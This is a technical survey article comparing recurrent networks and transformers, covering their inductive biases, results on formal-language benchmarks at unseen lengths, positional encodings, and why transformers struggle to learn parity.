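# Recurrent and Attention Architectures: Inductive Bias and Generalisation Beyond the Training Distribution

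## Recurrence, attention and what counts as a fair comparison

A sequence model is a neural network that takes a string of tokens (characters, words or pieces of words, digits, moves in a game) and returns a label for the string or a prediction of the next token. The two main kinds differ in how they store earlier tokens. A recurrent neural network, or RNN, keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it at every token. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and draws on all of them at once, through an operation called self-attention. Recurrent networks were the standard choice for language until *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a translation model with no recurrence, and transformers soon replaced them as the standard. In the last few years, recurrent layers have returned to large language models, mostly combined with attention.

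The choice between recurrence and attention affects a network's speed, which functions it can compute, which of those it learns from limited examples, and how it behaves on inputs unlike those examples, such as much longer ones. Each architecture extrapolates better than the other on some tasks.

### The two equations

In a recurrent network the state after token t depends on two things only, the state before it and the token itself:

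hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the vector that represents token t, and hₜ is the recurrent state, a vector or matrix of fixed size. The weights of the function f are learned during training, and the network applies the same f at every position. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes this as the general definition and gives a simple instance in which f multiplies the old state by one weight matrix and the token vector by another, adds the results, and replaces negative entries with zero. Any influence of the first token on the thousandth state must persist through 999 further applications of f.

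Attention has no such chain. Its formula covers all positions together:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ) V

Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of Q, K and V. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Vaswani and colleagues divide each score by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a key. Softmax then exponentiates the scaled scores in each row and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. (Scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.) The output for a token is the weighted average of the values. Vaswani and colleagues scale the scores because they suspect that dot products of long vectors grow large and push softmax into a region where its gradient almost vanishes. In a language model,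 a mask also sets the scores of later tokens to −∞, so that no prediction can use the text that follows it.

### Memory, training time and serial steps

A recurrent layer uses a fixed amount of memory however long the input is, while an attention layer must store a key and a value for every token so far. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much memory each type of layer needs in a model with seven billion parameters. After about 32,000 tokens, an attention layer with 32 heads (parallel copies of the attention operation, each with its own keys and values) stores 268 million numbers, which take up 512 MiB. The model's recurrent layer stores 0.55 million, which take up 1.05 MiB. If heads share keys and values in groups of four, the attention layer needs only 128 MiB, but its memory still grows with every token.

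*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) proves that the number of possible states of an attention layer's memory grows exponentially with the length of the input, which is enough to copy a string. The single vector that the layer reads from this memory has less capacity.

Attention is easier to parallelise than recurrence during training. The whole text is available from the start, so a machine can compute every query, key and score at the same time, whereas a recurrent network must compute h₁ before h₂. For n tokens, Vaswani and colleagues count a constant number of serial operations in an attention layer and n in a recurrent layer. Total computation grows as n²·d for attention and n·d² for recurrence, where d is the width of the network, so attention needs less computation than recurrence when n is smaller than d and more when n is larger.

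The same difference applies to gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) gives the length of a gradient's path as up to T steps in a recurrent network unrolled over T tokens, and as a constant number of steps between any two tokens in a transformer. Gradients tend to vanish or explode over a long chain of multiplications, which is the classic difficulty in training recurrent networks.

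But parallel training limits the number of serial steps a transformer can perform. A transformer with 32 layers performs 32 rounds of computation whether its input has ten tokens or a million. A recurrent layer performs one update per token, so the number of serial steps grows with the input. This matters for tasks in which every step needs the result of the one before, though some tasks that look serial have parallel shortcuts.

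### The families of architecture

Nonlinear RNNs are the classical kind, and the best known is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which controls its state with gates. In one common variant, the stored vector c follows cₜ = gₜ⊙cₜ₋₁ + (1 − gₜ)⊙zₜ, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, zₜ is new content, and each entry of the gate gₜ lies between 0 and 1. An entry near 1 preserves the old number and an entry near 0 replaces it. Both gₜ and zₜ depend nonlinearly on the previous state, so the network normally has to run one step at a time. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, partly avoid this by treating the n updates as n simultaneous equations. They guess all the states at once and correct the guess by Newton's method, in which each correction is a linear problem that a machine can solve in parallel. Three corrections were enough for their networks, which were LSTMs and GRUs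 (a related gated design) of up to seven billion parameters, adapted to simplify how the units of the state interact. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, object that this adaptation removes the mixing between units, and with it much of what makes these networks expressive.

Linear RNNs avoid the problem by design. Their update is Sₜ = AₜSₜ₋₁ + bₜ, where Aₜ and bₜ depend on the current token and never on the state. Two such updates in a row make a third of the same form:

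S₂ = A₂(A₁S₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)S₀ + (A₂b₁ + b₂)

A machine can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the pairs, and finish 65,536 tokens in 16 rounds. Merrill and colleagues compare architectures by the depth of the circuits they need, where each gate takes a bounded number of inputs. For inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, the depth is proportional to 16 to 20 for a transformer, at most about three times that for a linear RNN, and probably 256 to 400 for a nonlinear RNN. The estimate for the nonlinear RNN rests on standard conjectures about complexity and assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. With higher precision, the network is even harder to parallelise.

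What a linear RNN can do depends heavily on the form of Aₜ. In Mamba, a widely used example, Aₜ is diagonal, so each part of the state fades or persists on its own. Gated DeltaNet uses a richer update (here with the multiplication on the right):

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

The factor αₜ, between 0 and 1, lets old content decay. The bracket erases a share βₜ of whatever the matrix stores under the key kₜ, and the last term writes the value vₜ there. Multiplying Sₜ by a query reads the memory. If βₜ is close to 1, a query equal to kₜ returns almost exactly vₜ, because little of the old entry remains.

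Transformers alternate attention with small feed-forward networks that process each position separately. The original transformer had a stack of six layers on the input side and another six on the output side. Most current language models use a single stack with the mask described above. One of these is Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI and the main example later on.

Hybrid models contain both recurrent and attention layers. Olmo Hybrid has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer, and Mishra and colleagues use seven recurrent layers for each attention layer, a ratio they take from production models. The few attention layers are meant to handle exact retrieval from the text while the recurrent layers maintain a running state. Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H are other large hybrids.

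### Positional encodings and chain of thought

Attention does not take word order into account by itself. Without a mask, shuffling the other tokens leaves a token's output unchanged, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look alike. A positional encoding adds information about order. Vaswani and colleagues add sines and cosines of each token's position to its vector. Learned encodings worked equally well, but they chose sines and cosines because these might work at lengths beyond those seen in training. Later schemes rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position (RoPE) or subtract a penalty for distance from the attention scores (ALiBi). Recurrent layers process tokens in order and don't need positional encodings, so some hybrids drop them.

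In chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps that it can read back before it answers. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three formats, which can be illustrated with the sum of 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 modulo 5. With outcome supervision, the model receives the digits and produces only the answer, 0. With chain of thought, it reads all the digits before writing the running totals 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. In the aligned format, it gives each running total as the corresponding digit arrives. Ordinary chain of thought adds serial computation to a transformer because each total it writes goes back through all the layers, which does not happen in the aligned format. The aligned format is natural for a recurrent network, whereas ordinary chain of thought requires the network to recall digits that it may no longer hold.

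### One set of examples, two rules

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, point out that the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 has infinitely many possible continuations. Examples never single out a rule without some further assumption. A case closer to the experiments in later sections uses the thirty binary strings of one to four symbols, each labelled "yes" or "no". Rule A labels a string "yes" if it contains an odd number of 1s, and rule B does so if it contains exactly one or three 1s. The two rules agree on all thirty strings and first disagree on 11111.

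Expressivity, learnability and inductive bias are separate questions about a network trained on these strings. Expressivity concerns whether the architecture has any setting of its weights that computes rule A at every length. A recurrent network does, because it needs only one bit of state that flips at each 1. Learnability concerns whether gradient training reaches such a setting from a realistic amount of data. Inductive bias is what makes training end at A rather than B when both fit the data. As Delétang and colleagues note, this bias comes from the training method and the initial weights as well as the architecture, and gradient training cannot search every setting of the weights, so in practice it may not find a function that the network could compute. They trained each network from ten random starting points and reported the best score, because they wanted to know whether an architecture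 could learn the right algorithm at all. An average over the ten would instead measure how often it does.

Ebrahimi and colleagues describe a recurrent network as biased towards applying the same small update at each token, whatever the sequence's length. The network can access earlier tokens only through its state, so it has to update that state as each token arrives. A transformer can instead look back at all the earlier tokens and compute the answer from scratch, possibly by a different method for each length. They call the recurrent network's tendency "induction bias", after the induction step in a mathematical proof.

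Researchers disagree on how much designers should worry about an architecture's inductive bias. Delétang and colleagues hold that a stronger bias usually makes a model less universal, so designers have to find a balance. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues would make an architecture as expressive as possible, provided it remains trainable and scalable, and rely on the tendency of deep networks towards simple solutions. Rules A and B show the limit of that advice. An architecture that can express both still needs something to choose between them, and the simpler rule may not be the same for a network that counts as for one that flips a bit.

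Out-of-distribution generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data. Length generalisation is the special case where the new inputs are longer than any in training. A network that had learned rule B would score 100% on any test with strings of up to four symbols, including strings held back from training. On all strings of five symbols it would still score 97%, because it would get only 11111 wrong. Its accuracy would fall to 75% at eight symbols and to about 50%, which is chance, at twenty. So good accuracy at the training lengths doesn't show which rule the network has learned, and tests on slightly longer strings barely help.

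The same thing happens in practice. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained transformers to add bits modulo 2 (rule A) on strings of up to 20 symbols, using written chains of thought. They learned the task at those lengths but scored no better than chance at twice the length. LSTMs scored perfectly at twice the length in the aligned format, but fell to chance when they had to write the chain afterwards, so the format mattered as well as the architecture. A network that fails in this way may have learned a rule that works only at short lengths, or it may have a sound rule but positional encodings that were never trained at the new positions.

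### What a comparison can hold equal

When a recurrent network and a transformer perform differently, the cause might be the architecture or something else that differed between them. A comparison can match the models on parameter count, training compute, training data, memory used when running the trained model, or tuning effort. No experiment can match them on all five, because the architectures use the same resources differently.

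Comparisons between recurrent and attention architectures usually match parameter counts. *HELIX* (2026), a study of audio models, matches them layer by layer. It takes the parameter count of a recurrent block as the target, then uses a formula to find the feed-forward width that gives each attention block the same count. All six variants have about 8.3 million parameters.

Models with the same number of parameters can still differ greatly in depth, memory and sequential computation. Ebrahimi and colleagues compare a six-layer transformer of width 256 with a one-layer LSTM of width 768. A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights and an LSTM layer about 8d², excluding embeddings and biases. By these formulas, the two models have equal totals, since 12 × 6 × 256² = 8 × 768² = 4,718,592. On a string of 30 tokens, the LSTM carries 1,536 numbers from step to step, while the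 transformer ends with 92,160 in its store of keys and values. The LSTM performs 30 updates in series and the transformer performs six, one per layer.

The same parameters can also go into depth or into width, with drastic effects. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, trained networks to copy a string:

| Architecture | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
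|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Mamba appears unable to copy these strings when parameters are matched by adding layers, but the gap disappears when they are matched by adding width, which enlarges the state in each layer.

State size may also help explain why nonlinear RNNs have been considered poor language models. Their state is a vector, far smaller than the matrix in a linear RNN with the same number of parameters. Mishra and colleagues gave a nonlinear RNN a matrix state and compared it with other models, all with 410 million parameters and trained on the same data in the same order. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a score for next-token prediction in which lower is better, was 33.7 for a plain RNN, 25.8 for a GRU, and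 22.9 for both the new network and Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba. Much of the earlier deficit seems to have come from limited memory rather than nonlinearity, although the new network also differs from a GRU in other ways, such as having a gate that does not depend on the state.

Some studies therefore hold memory size constant or vary it deliberately. *Mamba-3* (2026) keeps parameter counts equal and plots prediction quality against state size, a proxy for inference speed. The comparison with Gated DeltaNet is still awkward because the two designs divide their state among heads differently.

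Two architectures can fairly be compared at a similar parameter count or at the same amount of training compute, and Merrill and colleagues used both methods. They cut Olmo Hybrid from 32 heads to 30 and changed the head sizes, which left it with 7.0 billion parameters, against 6.8 billion for Olmo 3, and about the same training speed. In their smaller experiments, they kept the layers, heads and width identical, let the parameter counts differ, and compared the models by the number of arithmetic operations in training. Models that use the same amount of arithmetic can still take different amounts of time to train, because a nonlinear RNN has to do most of its operations in sequence.

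Training data are easier to equalise, and one can also measure how much each architecture needs. Ebrahimi and colleagues search for the smallest training set with which each architecture learns the task.

Tuning is the easiest factor to overlook. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that attention worked on a recall test across a wide range of learning rates (the step size of training). Mamba scored near the maximum only within a narrow range, and near zero at most other rates. The grid of learning rates in an earlier study could miss that range. Testing both architectures at the same few learning rates therefore favours the more tolerant one, and can make difficulty in training look like a limit on what the architecture can express.

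Numbers from separate papers are harder still to compare. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, examines results on Long Range Arena, a set of tests with long inputs. The original Long Range Arena paper gives the transformer an average of 54.39 over five tasks. Later papers use the same five scores but add a sixth task, which the transformer failed, as 50, lowering the average to 53.66. One paper counts its own failures as 0. The relevant papers do not report parameter counts for these models, so readers cannot check whether the models were similar in size.

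## Fifteen algorithmic tasks tested at unseen lengths

Much of the debate about extrapolation goes back to a large study by Delétang and colleagues, which tested several architectures under the same protocol. They trained 20,910 models on fifteen tasks, such as reversing a string or adding two binary numbers. Training strings had 1 to 40 symbols and test strings had 41 to 500. Training ran for a million steps, with 128 newly generated examples at each step, so a shortage of training data can hardly explain a failure.

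Each network received the whole input, followed by one blank token for each symbol of the answer, and had to output the answer at those blank tokens. Its score is the percentage of symbols it got right, averaged over the unseen lengths. Guessing scores about 50% on tasks with binary answers and 20% on tasks where each answer is one of five digits. Delétang and colleagues counted 90% or more as success.

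### The Chomsky hierarchy

The fifteen tasks come from three levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, a classification of formal languages (sets of strings) that Noam Chomsky introduced in 1956. Each level corresponds to the simplest machine that can recognise its languages. These machines all have a controller with a fixed number of states but differ in the memory attached to it.

Regular languages need only a fixed number of states. Two states are enough to tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, and five are enough to follow a walk around a ring of five positions. Context-free languages need a stack, a pile of symbols where the machine can reach only the top one. A machine can reverse a string by pushing each symbol onto the stack and then popping them all off. It can't duplicate a string that way, because the copy must start with the first symbol, which is at the bottom of the stack.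 Duplication belongs to the context-sensitive level, where the machine has a tape of limited length and can reach every cell. The top level needs a Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape, and the study includes no tasks from that level.

The hierarchy ranks languages, but these tasks turn one string into another, so Delétang and colleagues ranked each task by the level of the machine that can carry out the conversion.

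Theory had already suggested how the networks would differ. Ackerman and Cybenko (2020), in *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages*, collected results for networks with finite precision and computation time proportional to input length. Under those conditions, plain RNNs and GRUs recognise exactly the regular languages, LSTMs can also count, and transformers cannot recognise some regular languages.

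To reach the higher levels, Delétang and colleagues attached external memory to a plain RNN, an idea that dates from the early 1990s. In their Stack-RNN, the RNN gives a weight to each of three actions (push, pop and do nothing), and the new stack is the weighted mixture of the outcomes. Because the mixture varies smoothly with the weights, gradient training can adjust them. The Tape-RNN can write and move by one cell, or jump left or right by the length of the input. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) notes that the designers supplied this jump by hand and that the best scores depend on it. The jump helps considerably in duplicating a string, because it takes the network from the end of what it has written back to the start in a single step.

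### Where the ranking holds and where it breaks

The table gives each architecture's best score on nine of the fifteen tasks, in per cent.

| Task | Memory needed | RNN | LSTM | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity check | states only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Modular arithmetic, no brackets | states only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24.2 |
| Cycle navigation | states only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61.9 |
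| Reverse string | stack | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Modular arithmetic, brackets | stack | 41.3 | 59.2 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 32.5 |
| Duplicate string | tape | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Binary addition | tape | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100 | 54.3 |
| Binary multiplication | tape | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |
| Bucket sort | tape, or five counters | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

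The plain RNN and its two extensions mostly follow the hierarchy, and their internal states suggest that they learned the expected algorithms. On parity, the RNN's states form four clusters, one for each combination of running result and latest symbol. On string reversal, the Stack-RNN pushes until the first blank token and then pops until the end. Every network failed on multiplication, where the number of steps required grows with the square of the input's length, while these networks perform a fixed number per token.

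The transformer's results don't fit this ranking of tasks by the type of memory they need. It failed three regular tasks in the table, including parity, whose answer changes whenever one symbol is flipped, yet it succeeded at bucket sort, which Delétang and colleagues place two levels higher. Bucket sort means putting a string of digits from 0 to 4 in order. The order of the input doesn't matter, so a network only has to count how often each digit occurs. An LSTM can do this because its memory cell can keep adding. A plain RNN can't keep a count that grows without limit, because the entries of its state stay within fixed bounds. The transformer beat the plain RNN by 64 points on bucket sort, the nominally harder task, but lost to it by 48 on parity.

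In cycle navigation, the walk around a ring, Delétang and colleagues found from the attention weights that the transformer attends equally to all moves of the same kind. Softmax weights add up to 1, so the result is a frequency rather than a count. One extra step to the right changes the frequency by 1/20 in a string of 20 moves but by only 1/500 in a string of 500. The internal states for the five possible answers form clear clusters at length 20 and gradually merge as the strings grow. Small errors also do more harm here than in sorting, because a count that is off by one gives the wrong position on the ring but makes only a few symbols wrong in a sorted string, at the borders between digits.

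Larger transformers did no better. Models with 5 to 25 layers, trained for 100,000 to 10 million steps, scored between 49.9% and 52.0% on parity and between 50.0% and 55.3% on duplication. Delétang and colleagues take this as a sign of a hard limit on what scaling can achieve. The evidence for that is thin, because their standard transformer was only 64 units wide and all of these runs used the same kind of positional encoding.

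### Positions that training never reached

Delétang and colleagues suspected that positional encodings caused the transformer's errors on longer strings. A transformer trained on strings of up to 40 symbols has never processed position 41, whereas a recurrent network has no position numbers. To check, they trained a transformer to reverse strings and projected its first-layer activations onto two dimensions. The activations for strings of length 50 looked much like those for length 40, but those for length 150 were completely different. This is consistent with their hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the change in activations causes the errors.

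A better test is to remove the unfamiliar positions and see on which tasks accuracy recovers. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) did this on the same fifteen tasks in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*. For each training batch, they drew random positions between 1 and 2,048 and sorted them, so a string of five symbols might receive positions 12, 340, 871, 1,205 and 1,990. The transformer still receives the order of the symbols, and by the end of training it has been trained on position numbers far beyond 500. Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points on average. The table compares the best ordinary encoding for each task with the best randomised one.

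| Task | Ordinary positions | Randomised positions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing duplicate | 56.5 | 100 |
| Reverse string | 62.3 | 95.1 |
| Bucket sort | 91.9 | 100 |
| Duplicate string | 52.8 | 75.1 |
| Cycle navigation | 61.9 | 73.6 |
| Binary addition | 54.3 | 64.5 |
| Modular arithmetic, no brackets | 24.2 | 28.1 |
| Parity check | 51.9 | 52.6 |

The diagnosis was right for string reversal and for "missing duplicate", in which the network fills in a hidden symbol in a string that repeats itself. Both tasks depend on finding the right place in the input. Accuracy improved on duplication and addition, but neither was solved. It hardly changed on parity and modular arithmetic, so those failures must have another cause. The original experiment already contained evidence of this for parity, which does not depend on the order of the symbols. A transformer with no positional encoding, and therefore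 no unfamiliar positions to handle, still scored only 51.9%.

Ruoss and colleagues say that they address only one cause of failure, and they mention another, that attention spreads more thinly over longer inputs. Their method also requires a maximum length fixed in advance. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) extends the idea by drawing positions from a continuous range, and also reports better generalisation to longer inputs.

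Another remedy is to leave out positional encodings. This doesn't work in the transformers above, which are encoders and have no causal mask. In a decoder, the type used for language models, the mask supplies information about order. For example, if an attention head gives equal weight to every token it can access, and the start token has value 1 while all others have value 0, the head outputs 1/t at position t. Later layers can work out the position from this output.

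In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved that a decoder can recover positions in its first layer without positional encoding. They also trained decoders with about 107 million weights on ten tasks, using examples up to length 20, and tested them up to length 40. Decoders without positional encoding had the best average rank. The T5 model's scheme ranked second. It uses one learned value for all distances above a threshold, so longer inputs don't require new values. RoPE and sinusoidal encodings did poorly. The average ranks compare the methods but don't show which tasks each one solves. The longest tests were also only twice the training length, while Delétang and colleagues tested at more than twelve times the training length.

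The advantage of no encoding also depends on which positions the alternative was trained on. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that the sinusoidal encodings in that comparison were trained only on early positions. When all positions occur in training, absolute encodings generalise better than no encoding, for example at finding an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and repeating what came after it. The signal 1/t carries less usable information than a full positional encoding.

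Work on language models has since narrowed down the problem in RoPE, whose rotations run at several speeds. Lévy, Videau and colleagues (2026) explain in *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* that the slowest rotations don't complete a single turn within the training length, so longer texts produce angles that did not occur in training. In models trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, switching off only the slow rotations kept predictions stable up to 16,000 tokens, while removing all positional information did not.

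### Encoders, best runs and single answers

Two of the study's best-known results, that transformers can't duplicate strings and that they can sort, hold for the encoder but not for the decoder that Delétang and colleagues also tested. The decoder produces its answer one symbol at a time and reads each symbol back. It scored 100% on duplication, compared with the encoder's 52.8%, but only 40.4% on bucket sort, compared with 91.9%. They suggest that duplication became easy because each output symbol is a constant distance from the input symbol it copies, which relative encodings can exploit. Reversal has no such constant distance, and the decoder scored only 53.5% on it.

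The best run can also score far above the average. Over ten random starts, the LSTM averaged 79% on bucket sort, with a best score of 99%, and the Tape-RNN averaged 66% on missing duplicate, with a best score of 100%. For each task, the transformer's score is the best of 150 runs (five encodings, three learning rates and ten starts), while the plain RNN and the LSTM had only 30 runs each. Because the best run was chosen by test score, the extra runs favour the transformer, which makes its failures on the regular tasks more convincing.

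None of the networks could write out intermediate steps, but doing so doesn't necessarily help a transformer. When Kazemnejad and colleagues trained their decoders to write such steps, the steps helped only with addition, whatever the positional encoding or the format of the steps.

### Repeating the comparison

Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, object that the Chomsky hierarchy applies to machines that accept or reject strings, so experiments that convert one string into another cannot place a network in it. They recast most of the tasks as yes-or-no questions. For example, a network judges whether 45134#13445 is correct rather than sorting 45134. Half of the negative examples are random strings, and most of the others differ from a correct string by only a few edits. All the networks had five layers and about 64,000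 parameters and trained on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols.

The recurrent networks did best on most of the 18 languages. The architectures again differed on parity, where the LSTM averaged 90%, the plain RNN 71% and the transformer 56%. On bucket sort the order was new, with the plain RNN first at 84%, followed by the LSTM at 69% and the transformer at 63%. Butoi and colleagues think the plain RNN may have gained from extra layers, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and a different activation function. The transformer used only sinusoidal encodings, and Ruoss and colleagues' encoder had scored just 30% on bucket sort with the same encodings.

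The order also changed on "even pairs", the task of checking whether a string's first and last symbols are equal. Both recurrent networks had scored 100% on it in the original study. Here the transformer averaged 99%, the LSTM 83% and the plain RNN 60%. Even pairs was a yes-or-no question in both studies, so the new order must come from changes other than the switch to that format, such as the fixed training set, the new way of sampling strings or the transformer's mask.

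Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, kept the original lengths, 1 to 40 in training and 41 to 500 in testing, and reported averages over three runs. They included Gated DeltaNet, the linear RNN in Olmo Hybrid:

| Task | RNN | LSTM | Gated DeltaNet | Transformer (ALiBi) | Transformer (randomised RoPE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity check | 100 | 100 | 53.4 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
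| Modular arithmetic | 100 | 100 | 76.5 | 54.4 | 31.4 |
| Cycle navigation | 100 | 60.3 | 25.8 | 21.6 | 23.3 |
| Even pairs | 77.4 | 100 | 52.2 | 61.1 | 91.5 |

On parity and cycle navigation, Gated DeltaNet scores much closer to the transformers than to the plain RNN, so recurrence alone is evidently not enough and the form of the update matters. The plain RNN, however, struggles to retain early information. On tasks where only the first one, two or four symbols determine the answer, its averages ranged from 61% to 99%, while the LSTM's never fell below 97%.

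The best results in that study came from a network that is neither a conventional RNN nor a transformer. It merges tokens in pairs, as a parallel computer does with the updates of a linear RNN, but it learns the merging operation. It needs nine rounds of merging for 500 tokens. Pert and colleagues report 100% on 18 of their 21 regular tasks, including all four in the table.

The regular tasks have since become standard tests for new linear RNNs, as in *DeltaProduct* (2025). *Structured Linear CDEs* (2025) trains models on lengths up to 40 and tests them on lengths up to 256. Its most accurate parallelisable models update the state by mixing its entries in blocks instead of decaying each one separately. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) reports that such a network solves modular arithmetic without brackets but, like the LSTM in the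 original study, struggles with the version with brackets, which requires a stack.

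## Parity: a function transformers can represent but rarely learn

The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. In the fifteen-task study, no remedy raised the transformer's accuracy on parity much above chance. Yet a transformer with as few as two layers can compute parity, and most of the difficulty is in training it to do so.

### Working out 1011

A recurrent network that flips one bit of state at each 1 has the update hₜ = hₜ₋₁ ⊕ xₜ, where ⊕ means "exclusive or". Starting from 0, the string 1011 produces the states 1, 1, 0, 1, and the final 1 means "odd". If the second symbol becomes a 1, the states are 1, 0, 1, 0 and the answer changes to "even". The final state changes by just as much in a string of a million symbols. (Not every linear RNN can perform this flip.)

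The simplest attention head gives every symbol the same weight and outputs the average, which is 0.75 for 1011 and 1 for 1111. The layers above must then turn the averages 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 into even, odd, even, odd and even.

In a string of n symbols, flipping one symbol changes the average by 1/n. With n = 1,000, a string with 500 ones has an average of 0.500 and even parity, while a string with 501 ones has an average of 0.501 and odd parity. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format widely used to train language models, 0.501 rounds to 0.5, so the two averages become identical. Even with exact numbers, the later layers must compute a function that switches between "even" and "odd" a thousand times as the average goes from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.001 in the average gives the wrong answer.

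### From an impossibility proof to a working construction

Attention could avoid the averaging by concentrating on a few symbols, but parity depends on all of them. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) uses this to prove that transformers with "hard" attention, where each head reads only the position with the highest score, cannot compute parity for strings of every length. Hahn shows that one can fix, say, 10% of the symbols so that the output depends on at most c of the rest, where c does not grow with string length. Some symbols, when set to the right value, get the highest score from many heads, so fixing them stops those heads from reading anything else. After this is repeated for each layer, almost all the free symbols in a long string have no effect on the output, even though flipping any one of them changes the parity.

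The argument fails for rules where a few symbols are enough to determine the answer. For example, a hard-attention head can check that a string contains only 1s by looking for a 0.

Hahn proves a weaker result for real transformers, which use softmax to spread attention over all positions. With fixed weights, changing one earlier symbol changes the final activation by at most a constant divided by the string length n. The network's probabilities for odd and even strings therefore converge as strings grow, and its cross-entropy (the training loss) approaches that of guessing. This limits the network's confidence but not its accuracy, because a network that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.5001 has perfect accuracy. The proof also assumes that no part of the network can magnify small differences without limit.

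Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer that computes parity at every length. It converts the count of 1s into a position and then checks whether that position is odd:

1. A head in the first layer averages the symbols, which gives k/n, where k is the number of 1s.
2. The feed-forward network compares k/n with each position's encoding, i/n, and marks the position where i = k. It uses the expression max(0, k−i−1) − 2max(0, k−i) + max(0, k−i+1), which equals 1 when i = k and 0 at every other whole number. All the terms are divided by n.
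3. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and another attends more to even ones. The difference between their outputs is positive if the marked position is odd.

For 1011, k is 3, the network marks the third position, and 3 is odd.

This network gave the right answer on every string that Chiang and Cholak tested, at lengths up to 1,000, but its output is tiny for long strings. When the length n (including an extra token at the start) is even, the output is ±2tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly the two heads favour their positions. The mark has a height of 1/n, and the heads reduce it by roughly another factor of n. At n = 1,000, the network gives the correct answer a probability of at most 0.5000005.

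Chiang and Cholak's network is correct without layer normalisation, but adding it can restore the network's confidence. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0, it scales even the smallest signal up to a fixed size, which breaks the assumption in Hahn's proof and allows arbitrarily low cross-entropy. In practice ε is positive, often 10⁻⁵, and the network still loses confidence as strings grow.

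Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings, and tried many other settings, but training never found such a solution. They then varied the single weight in their own solution that computes k/n. The loss is zero when the weight is exactly 1, but it oscillates wildly on either side. For example, if the weight is 1.002, a string with 500 ones produces 501/n, the network marks position 501, and the answer is wrong. Gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss, which here gives almost no indication of where the solution is.

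### Average sensitivity

Parity is an extreme case of a property that researchers can measure for any yes-or-no function of a string. The sensitivity of a function f at a string x, written s(x, f), is the number of single-symbol flips that change the answer. Average sensitivity is the mean over all 2ⁿ strings of length n:

asₙ(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ s(x, f)

Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity, so parity has an average sensitivity of n, the maximum for strings of length n. The first-bit function, which returns only the first symbol, has an average sensitivity of 1.

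Majority, which is true when a string has more 1s than 0s, lies in between. With three symbols, 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0, because no single flip changes the majority. The other six strings have sensitivity 2, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5. In long strings, a flip matters only if the numbers of 1s and 0s are almost equal. About 1/√n of all strings are that close, and in those about half of the n flips change the answer, so the average sensitivity grows as √n. For 1,001 symbols it is about 25, compared with 1,001 for parity.

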